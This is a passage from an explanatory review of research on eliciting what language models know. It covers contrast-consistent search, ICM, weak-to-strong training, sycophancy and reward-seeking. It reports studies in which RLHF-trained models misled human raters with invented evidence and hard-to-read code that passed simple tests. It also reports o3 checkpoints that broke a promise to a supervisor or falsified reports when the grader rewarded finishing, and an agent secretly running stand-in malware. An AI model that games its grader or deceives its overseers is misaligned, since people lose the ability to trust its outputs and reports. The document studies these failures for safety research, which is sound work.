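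On present evidence, models do represent truth, or at least what they treat as true, separately from the beliefs of a character, a past era or a user they are going along with. When Zhu and colleagues compared prominence directly, truth was much more prominent than belief. No comparable measurement is available for the opinions of present-day raters, and a probe's accuracy would not provide one, as the two-feature model illustrated. In that model, even a faint concept of the rater's verdict could eventually prevail over truth. The few heads in Mistral that tracked what Noor believed might be enough for a student to learn to follow belief instead.

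## Tests in which another concept is more prominent

In the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, truth was more prominent than a character's belief. The salience explanation also predicts that if another concept is more prominent than the intended one, the model will learn that concept instead. The clearest tests use methods that have no labels, or labels only for easy questions. With so little supervision, what these methods learn depends almost entirely on which concepts are prominent in the pretrained model.

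Unlabeled methods can fail because the model lacks the intended concept or because it represents another concept more prominently. Yang and Park's models, which were never trained on text connecting the Americas to the rest of the world, are an example of the first case. A probe trained on correct labels helps to distinguish the two. If that probe works and the unlabeled method doesn't, the concept was present but less prominent. If both fail, the concept may be absent, or present only in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A better prompt or a few labels might help when the concept is less prominent, but they cannot supply a missing one.

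### Searching for consistent answers

Collin Burns's case for a short list of truth-like features relied on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the difference in wording, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then train a linear probe to turn the activations of a statement $x$ into a probability $p(x)$ that it is true, by minimizing

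$$\left[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over all the pairs, where $x^+$ is the "Yes" version and $x^-$ the "No" version. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term measures confidence and is small only if the probe gives one version a low probability. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that answers 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25. The formula contains no labels.

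CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. The labeled probe used the same activations as CCS, so those activations contained much of the information that CCS missed. When a misleading prompt presented a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because the model imitated the mistakes.

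The loss does not determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept whichever was more accurate on the test questions. A reader pointed out, in a review posted under Burns's 2022 essay on the method, that this guarantees at least 50 percent accuracy, an advantage the other methods did not have.

In a simpler test, Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two activations in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. PCA does not use consistency, yet it averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, almost as much as CCS. This suggests that truth, or something close to it, was often the most prominent difference between the pairs. It also makes the success of CCS weak evidence for Burns's argument that consistency singles out truth.

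### A planted word and a character's opinion

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) showed that it does not. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, they proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. For example, a probe could answer 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the question contains the letter "z", and the reverse if it doesn't. The two answers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The team also proved that reversing an existing probe's answers on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided the loss treats high and low probabilities alike.

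The proofs cover all possible probes, but a linear probe can express only some of these properties. They therefore show that the loss gives no reason to expect truth, and leave open what CCS will find in practice. An extension of the two-feature model suggests an answer. Let $t$ be the correct answer to a question and $a$ some other property of it, such as a character's opinion, each +1 or −1. Let $l$ be +1 for the "Yes" version and −1 for the "No" version. A version is true when $t\,l = 1$ and agrees with the character when $a\,l = 1$, so suppose the model's activations are

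$$x = l\,(s_t\,t\,e_t + s_a\,a\,e_a),$$

where $e_t$ and $e_a$ are perpendicular directions and $s_t$ and $s_a$ are their scales. Both features change sign between the two versions, so both are perfectly consistent. The difference within a pair is $2(s_t\,t\,e_t + s_a\,a\,e_a)$. If $t$ and $a$ are unrelated, PCA picks truth when $s_t$ is larger and the opinion when $s_a$ is larger. If they are positively correlated, PCA picks a mixture, but wherever they disagree the mixture still follows the one with the larger scale.

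When the labels matched the rater's verdict, training could favor truth at first but came to favor the verdict as it continued. A method without labels finds truth as long as truth is the more prominent of the two, since there are no labels to shift it toward the verdict later. If truth is less prominent, there are also no labels to correct the method.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They began with film reviews that the methods were supposed to sort into positive and negative. They added "banana" to a random half of the reviews and "shed" to the rest. PCA and a clustering method, which had worked well on the original reviews, now sorted them by the added word and did no better than chance at judging their sentiment. They also trained CCS 50 times from different starting weights, and a substantial number of those probes detected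 the added word with 100 percent accuracy. Plots of the activations showed two large groups, one for each word, with a fainter division by sentiment within them, so the model still represented sentiment, but less prominently than the added word.

CCS can find the word even though "banana" appears in both versions of a pair. A direction that detected only "banana" would give both versions the same score and so be inconsistent. But according to the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' companion post, the network also encodes the combination of the added word and the answer, in a direction that subtracting the averages does not remove. This combination corresponds to $a\,l$ in the model above.

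Planting random words in a dataset is unrealistic, so the team next added a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All the methods that used no labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. With an instruction-tuned model, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. The researchers acknowledge that the methods may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, because a feature that checks whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice would give the same result.

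In a further experiment, the prompt showed Alice's opinion through examples without stating it. She identified the topics of short texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate. The team had less success with broader beliefs. Their companion post describes a dataset of claims designed to reveal whether CCS would pick up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but it produced only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. They suspected that the model, their code or the features themselves were at fault, and most of them still thought their hypothesis had a 90 to 95 percent chance of being right. The evidence that an opinion can be more prominent than truth thus comes from opinions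 that the prompt states or demonstrates, which are probably easier for a model to represent than those of an unseen rater.

The wording of a prompt could also change the result without adding a competing concept. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods performed poorly on Chinchilla's activations with a standard prompt. They did better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths, whether or not it attributed those answers to a professor. This sensitivity is a problem for using the methods to find out what a model knows, because the correct answers were the same under each prompt.

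### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues responded to this criticism with internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label-free method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It asks for more than consistency. The labels must also predict one another, a property that Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability and that favors labels expressing a single concept the pretrained model already understands. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

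$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D),$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for a label when its prompt contains the other labeled examples, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When the task is to compare replies, for instance, A and B cannot each be better than the other.

One small example has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, the reverse, and a similar pair comparing cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The rules require one true and one false label in each pair. Given that honesty is more harmless than lying, the model can predict that correct code is more harmless than cheating. The opposite labels would also be consistent with each other, but the model assigns them a lower probability because it has learned what "harmless" means. ICM can therefore use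 the task description to choose between the two labelings, which CCS cannot do.

There are far too many possible labelings to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give eight randomly chosen examples random labels.
2. Choose another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Look for contradictions with the other labels and resolve them in whichever way gives the highest score.
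4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search continues.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the start, but less than a 1 percent chance once the temperature reaches 1. Accepting such changes early helps the search escape bad starting labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

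The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 models that learned from ICM's labels (first column of figures), models that learned from other labels (second), and CCS at its best layer (third).

| Task | ICM (%) | Other labels (%) | CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1, correct labels | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0, correct labels | 63.0 |
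| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5, human labels | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5, correct labels | Not reported |

The TruthfulQA result is encouraging for the salience explanation, because popular misconceptions are a natural alternative to the truth there. The 70-billion-parameter model mostly labeled the answers by whether they were true, although it may have seen some of the questions in pretraining. On Alpaca, the test labels were the majority votes of four people, so the intended concept was close to what raters approve of. A model that had seen no ratings predicted those votes better than one trained on the ratings of individual people. The same method therefore elicited the intended concept in both tasks, truth in one and human preference in the other.

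ICM's labels were useful even though some were wrong. When Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, models that learned from them did worse than models that learned from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, mistakes that fit the model's concept do less harm than mistakes that fit no concept, though the comparison used the model's own mistakes, not a rater's.

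The blog task tested knowledge that people lack. Five hired annotators identified the male author only 60 percent of the time, and Llama did poorly when it learned from their labels. Llama did almost as well with ICM as with correct labels. The task resembles the superhuman questions that Burns proposed for separating a model's beliefs from human opinion, but people had no strong, mistaken opinion to compete with the right answer.

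The team also trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on these labels, and used the reward model to train the assistant. Overall, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude Opus 4, so they reflect that model's criteria for a good reply. Wen and colleagues had earlier trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and another reward model rated that assistant above its human-supervised counterpart.

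Human labels could still help. On two hard parts of a test for reward models, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but one based on Claude Sonnet 4 and trained on 5,000 human labels scored 66 percent. The labels either taught the model something new or brought out a concept that ICM could not find.

ICM did no better than chance on the poems about the sun, which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a concept is absent from a model or just less prominent than another. Wen and colleagues say that the judge's preference was not salient. But the model surely had the concept of mentioning the sun, and ordinary ideas about good poetry were more prominent under that task description.

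### When the prompt asks for the less prominent concept

Most of these tests gave the methods favorable conditions. Truth was usually prominent, right and wrong answers were about equally common, and every question had an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced datasets that removed each of these advantages.

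Their main example starts from GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. One problem asks how many pencils are in each of a boy's ten boxes. Suppose one solution gives the right answer, 5, and another gives 4. The model sees both, followed by the claim that the first is more correct than the second, and has to judge the claim true or false. In the altered version, the prompt adds that the user is unsure but a professor has given an answer. The professor's answer always matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so a method that always agreed with the professor would score 50 percent. For comparison, the researchers instead added punctuation to one solution, or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

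They tested several kinds of method on pretrained Llama 3.1 models. Some used no labels: a direct question to the model, CCS, PCA, and bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's answers to some questions as examples in the prompt for others, over several rounds. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had compared simple alternatives with ICM, and bootstrapping had come close to ICM's accuracy with far less compute, so bootstrapping stood in for ICM here. Another method was a linear truth probe trained only on easy statements that one number is larger than another, and the rest were combinations of these methods.

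The table summarizes the results. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is guessing.

| Test | Difficulty | Result | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A professor's opinion | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points | |
| GSM8K | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points | |
| GSM8K | Changed tense | Most stayed within 2 points | |
| LIAR: is a political statement correct? | Political leaning | Labels matched leaning better than correctness | Combinations of PCA directions |
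| Civil Comments: is a comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | Labels matched toxicity about as well or better | Bootstrapped prompting |
| Ctrl-Z: are these computer commands malicious? | At least 99 percent of training examples safe | AUROC no higher than 0.75 | Easy-to-hard probe with the larger model, 0.87 |
| GSM8K mixed with political opinions | No right answer to the opinions | Relative confidence below 60 percent | None |

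The professor had a substantial effect, but it was far from complete. If a method normally scores 80 percent and follows the professor on a third of the problems, its score falls by 10 points, to $\tfrac23 \times 80 + \tfrac13 \times 50 = 70$ percent. Most methods seem to have mixed the two concepts. PCA might do this if the model stored them in overlapping directions.

LIAR and Civil Comments are more realistic tests because the competing features were already in the data. LIAR contains statements from a fact-checking website, and the correctness of these statements was unrelated to their political leaning. Every method labeled them mainly by politics when prompted to identify left-wing statements, and nearly every method still did so when prompted to identify factually correct ones. On Civil Comments, prompts about sexual content also mostly produced labels for toxicity. The task description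 had been enough for ICM to find the intended concept on TruthfulQA and Alpaca, but on these two datasets it often failed to select the concept it named.

Canavan and colleagues conclude that political leaning and toxicity are more salient than correctness and sexual content. They infer this largely from the results it is meant to explain, so the argument is again at risk of being circular. PCA partly avoids this problem because its first direction is the one with the most variance. On LIAR, that direction tracked political leaning, so politics was more prominent by one independent measure. Prompting methods do not look for variance, yet they failed in the same way.

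It is harder to say whether correctness was outranked on LIAR or largely absent. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to check an obscure politician's statistic. But the combined PCA directions matched correctness better than politics, even though no correct labels were used to choose the concept, which suggests that the model represented correctness at least partly. Sexual content is the clearer case, because even a small language model should be able to detect it.

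### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

A concept can also lose prominence because the training examples hardly vary in it. For example, someone who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless code to train on. In the two-feature model, subtracting the averages multiplies the scale of truth by $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the share of correct claims. This factor is 1 when half the claims are correct and about 0.2 when 99 percent are, so a competing feature only a fifth as prominent as truth is in balanced data could become the more prominent one. If every claim is correct, the factor is zero, and subtracting the averages removes truth from the training data entirely.

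The math results only partly fit this. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA both did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on balanced data, but did as well or better when trained only on incorrect solutions. The model above assumes that the network represents all incorrect solutions as equally false. If some are more obviously wrong than others, the activations would still vary along the truth direction, and the methods may have found this variation.

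The computer commands came from an AI agent that was either doing an assigned task or secretly downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. Methods trained without labels did poorly even when half of the training sequences were safe, and often did worse when 99 or 100 percent were safe. In a companion post, the researchers attribute the poor results partly to salient but irrelevant features such as length. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers avoided this problem because its training did not include those sequences. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS trained on balanced sequences reached 0.75. The smaller model therefore contained relevant information that training on the easy labels did not fully capture.

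The final test mixed math solutions with opinions, such as whether the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to opinions. The researchers measured this as

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\,\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\,\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\,\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2},$$

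where $G$ and $P$ are the scores for math and politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If the opinions all score at the math average, the result is 100 percent. If the two sets of scores are distributed identically, it is 50 percent. None of the methods without correct labels for the task reached 60 percent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. If the averages are equal, a value of 60 percent means that the scores for opinions are spread about four fifths as widely as those for math.

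The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate math from politics, a prominent difference between the examples that had nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapped prompting did well on math, but Canavan and colleagues report that it then marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. These political questions had no correct answer that could have been absent or outranked. The method treated a different concept as truth, and its confidence did not indicate the problem.

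### Attempts to recover the outranked concept

If truth is present but less prominent, a method might still find it by looking beyond the most prominent feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the possibility that even the next most salient feature after the "Yes" or "No" ending may not be knowledge. It groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts the averages within each group. If one group contained the "banana" reviews and another the "shed" reviews, this would remove the effect of the added word and leave the sentiment. However, when the competing feature was the professor's opinion, Canavan and colleagues found that the method did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA.

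They also tried ensembles that added up the scores from 128 or 256 directions, either random or the leading PCA directions, in the hope that truth would be one of them. One version chose the sign of each direction so that it agreed with the others on most examples. Another gave more weight to directions that did well on the easy number comparisons. This second version is close to Burns's plan of listing the truth-like features and then using a little information to choose among them.

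Each direction's weight grows exponentially with its AUROC on the easy questions. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, which should be enough to recover truth if a single direction represents it in both tasks. But if the direction that tracks correct math solutions has an AUROC of only 0.6 on number comparisons, it gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.5, and a direction for the professor's opinion that is three times as prominent will still outweigh it. Rescaling all the directions to equal variance would remove that advantage, but accuracy fell when Canavan and colleagues tried it, perhaps because many of the lower-variance directions contained little except noise.

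They also tried a more direct mixture, training a single probe on the CCS loss for hard questions and correct labels for easy ones. Like the ensembles, it helped sometimes but not reliably. PCA ensembles, for instance, avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments, where bootstrapped prompting succeeded. No method did well on all three kinds of challenge.

These tests did not include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so a method that changes the model's representations might do better. Most of them also used a model with only 8 billion parameters. But the researchers knew the correct answers, and even used them to decide which end of an unlabeled direction meant "true". A developer choosing a method for questions that nobody can answer would have no correct answers to check against, and a probe that had learned the professor's opinion would look just as consistent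 and confident as one that had learned the truth.

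## Training on what raters approve

In the tests without labels, nothing could correct a method that had settled on the wrong concept. Developers of chat models have labels, but these record what raters approved of, which is not always what is true. If a rater prefers a persuasive wrong answer to a dull right one, training rewards the wrong one. The rater's judgment therefore fits every label, including the mistaken ones that the truth does not fit.

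The usual remedy for a competing concept does not work on a model that has learned to predict its ratings. Warstadt and colleagues turned models away from surface rules by adding sentences on which the surface rule and the grammatical rule disagreed. A developer can likewise correct cases that raters misjudged, but training then rewards matching the corrected ratings, and the model will learn to predict those too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* makes this argument about graders in general, meaning any process that scores a model's outputs. Training cannot penalize a model for correctly anticipating its grader, because its outputs earn high reward.

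### Students that can predict their supervisor

Burns and colleagues raised the problem as an objection to their own experiments. A future model that is very good at predicting people might learn from human labels to answer as a person would, like the human simulator in the vault problem, and never use its better knowledge. The students in those experiments had much less opportunity to fail this way, because nobody had pretrained them to imitate small networks.

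Burns and colleagues also offer a conjecture that makes the objection testable. If two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels should generalize worse. The salience explanation predicts the same result, since the two models differ only in how available the competing concept is. The test doesn't need human raters, because an experimenter can make a supervisor's errors easier or harder to predict without changing how many there are.

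The researchers first tested a case where the supervisor was a linear probe on only the first few activation values of a mid-sized model on SciQ questions. The student was a probe on a larger set of the same values, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra values a weight of zero. The supervisor was trained on 10,000 correctly labeled questions and then labeled another 13,000 for the student. Students did little better than their supervisors, and they agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right.

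Next, Burns and colleagues took the correct labels and randomly flipped some until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. The only change from the earlier experiment was that the errors no longer followed a pattern.

The experiment most informative about human raters combined the two cases. The researchers took labels from a supervisor that used 300 activation values, then flipped some of them at random. The student, which used all the values, was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, because it had removed the noise but kept the bias. A student of a human rater might likewise filter out lapses of attention and typing errors while learning every misconception the rater consistently holds.

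### The same number of errors in different places

The researchers then fine-tuned whole models on labels with different kinds of error. In each version they matched the error rate of a real weak supervisor and changed only which labels were wrong:

- the items that the weak supervisor itself got wrong
- items chosen at random
- the longest items
- the shortest items
- the items on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
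- the items which that strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

The results varied widely between these versions, so the accuracy of a set of labels is a poor predictor of what a student will learn. The course of training also differed. Students often showed the early rise and later decline described above when the labels contained the weak supervisor's own errors. They learned the mistakes much faster when the errors were on the longest items, and they often kept improving to the end when the errors were random.

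Length affected the model here, whereas the models Warstadt and colleagues tested mostly ignored sentence length, even when it fitted every label. Those models could use a grammatical rule that explained the labels equally well, but here only length explained the errors. A model can learn a concept it would normally ignore if the concept is easy to detect and explains errors that nothing else does.

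In the most extreme version, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with the weak supervisor's verdict, in a form such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 for the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it was 0.046, compared with about 0.8.

The students knew as much science as before and learned from the same labels, but making the supervisor's opinion easy to read was enough to remove nearly all of the gain. This is the strongest evidence so far that a prominent concept of the truth does not guarantee benign generalization. The earlier Bayesian calculation supports the same conclusion, because once the supervisor's opinion takes fewer bits to specify than the truth, no number of labels makes the truth more probable than both the supervisor's opinion and the unrelated rules, whatever the error rate.

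The confidence loss failed because it helps only when the student's own answer differs from the supervisor's label. A student that has learned to read the verdict from the prompt agrees with its supervisor, so the loss reinforces the copying. Results varied considerably across tasks (the average had a margin of error of 0.108), and the confidence loss still helped on several of them.

A model has to predict what human raters will think, because their verdicts are not written into the questions, and it will sometimes be wrong. Human opinion must be harder for a language model to predict than a stated verdict, and is probably easier to predict than GPT-2's errors, but nobody has measured where it falls between the two. Burns and colleagues suggest checking this directly by having third-graders supervise a strong model.

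### Flattery and persuasion

Users, unlike raters, often state their opinions, and early research on approval training found that models agreed with those opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chat model to get high scores from the reward model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five leading assistants of the time consistently told users what they wanted to hear. The ratings encouraged this, since replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data. Both people and reward models also sometimes chose a well-written flattering reply over a correct one.

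Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when raters cannot easily check an answer. They used human feedback methods to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output. The trained models convinced more people but were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. Some models learned to invent or select evidence for a wrong answer. Others wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests a hurried person would try.

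Nobody had asked for persuasion, so this is a clear case of approval training producing unintended behavior. It is weaker evidence about which concept the models learned. A model could learn to write unreadable programs because they earned reward, without representing a reader at all. To show that the rater's judgment itself guides a model, researchers have to change what the model takes that judgment to be and see whether its behavior changes.

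### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published such an experiment in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They introduce the problem with a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model's behavior follows what the developer wants or what the grader rewards. The two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

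The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, could not just state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because capable models tended to identify the setup as a test. One model sided with the users after predicting that graders would reward this. The team therefore fine-tuned models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the preferences as facts, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents described what each party wanted but never how AI models responded, so a model could not learn the behavior by imitating the text.

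Documents about the grader alone gave ambiguous results. A model might read that the grader likes a certain coding style, infer that users must like it too, and adopt it to please the users. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored one style. It concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and switched. The researchers solved this by always setting two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of programs in which the two copies use $f$, the measure is

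$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that behavior moved with the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In nearly every comparison, the measure favored the party that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the training may have been too light to reverse it.

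They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 fine-tuned copies, covering every pairing of grader, users, leadership and an invented European law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The grader's influence grew during training relative to each of the other three. In pairings without the grader, the balance stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

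Højmark and colleagues also tested a moral choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
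| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high in the late one, when the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing barely affected it. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word more often than the early checkpoint did, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. This good behavior lasts only as long as the model thinks that honesty earns reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

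The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code. It is uncertain how far the results apply to human approval, since a person's judgment is harder to predict and often closer to what the developer intended. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives a reason to expect the concept to be widespread, describing users, developers and graders as natural abstractions that are useful for any capable trained model to represent. Wentworth had used the same idea to argue that models would have a concept of human values, but if the paper is right, the idea supports the competing concept just as well.

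### How a trait spreads without being the target

Højmark and colleagues expected the grader's influence to grow because following the grader earns reward in almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by a group led by Teun van der Weij, formalizes this kind of reasoning mathematically. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits so that developers can address them.

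The basic mechanism resembles natural selection, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be 1 for responses that show a trait and 0 for the rest, and let $w$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies a response's relative frequency. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common the trait is as

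$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Training can reinforce the trait just because the trait accompanies whatever causes the reward. In a small simulation, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with that quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

The variety of the training tasks can also matter. In an invented example, each task has its own trick that earns reward only in that task, while working out what the grader wants earns reward in every task. At the start, the model is 1,000 times as likely to use the trick as to think about the grader. Putting all the training into one strategy would raise the logarithm of that strategy's weight by 10. If the training is spread evenly over $k$ tasks, each trick gains $10/k$, because it earns reward only in its own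 task. Thinking about the grader gains the full 10, assuming the habit carries over completely between tasks. The logarithm of the ratio of its weight to any one trick's weight therefore rises by $10(1-1/k)$.

| Number of tasks | Odds after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 for the trick |
| 2 | About 7 to 1 for the trick |
| 4 | About 2 to 1 for the grader |
| 10 | About 8 to 1 for the grader |

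*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. Even when reasoning about reward starts out very improbable, it dominates by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The less probable the reasoning is at the start, the more variety is required, roughly following a power law.

These arguments explain why a model would learn something general, but not why it would learn to think about the grader rather than do the task as intended. Doing the task as intended also earns reward in every task, except where the grader is wrong. To extend the example, suppose that the intended approach starts 1,000 times as likely as thinking about the grader, and that the grader withholds reward from it in 10 percent of cases. After the same amount of training, the intended approach is still 368 times as likely. After ten times as much, thinking about the grader is about 22 times as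 likely as the intended approach. Varied tasks rule out the narrow tricks, and the grader's mistakes then determine which of the two general strategies the model learns. The slow change is at least consistent with the grader's growing influence during the o3 run. It also suggests that a developer who wants to train for longer needs a more accurate grader.

### Cases where approval training worked

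Approval training has also produced the intended behavior on inputs that raters rarely or never judged. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT on ratings of almost entirely English text. The model could still answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA more often than GPT-3 did, although those questions are about common misconceptions that raters may share. The salience explanation easily accounts for these results if the pretrained model already had a general concept of doing what an instruction asks.

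OpenAI reported that rewarding a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its behavior well beyond those scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The model improved in subjects it had not been trained on and on general tests of alignment, and it better resisted prompts meant to push it into a harmful role. Two other models showed much weaker effects. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

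Neither result shows that approval training leads to truth where raters are wrong. People or models could judge the answers in these tests, and the tests reward what the grader rewarded, so a model that follows its grader would also do well. The blog-authorship task described earlier comes closer to testing the claim, because the annotators were often wrong and there was an independent answer to check against. Llama did poorly on that task when it learned from their labels. InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA is perhaps the best evidence that approval training can lead to truth in such cases, but raters who look things up can reject common misconceptions, so the ratings may have been right.

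*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) found no growth in the grader's influence when it applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for the effect to develop. The method may also have missed it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

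### Selecting a concept or making it prominent

In the o3 results, reinforcement learning may have selected a concept of the grader that was already prominent, which would fit the salience explanation, or it may have made a faint concept prominent. If training only selects between existing concepts, a developer could measure how prominent the intended concept and the concept of the grader are in the pretrained model and predict which one training will select. That measurement could be falsely reassuring if training can also make a faint concept prominent.

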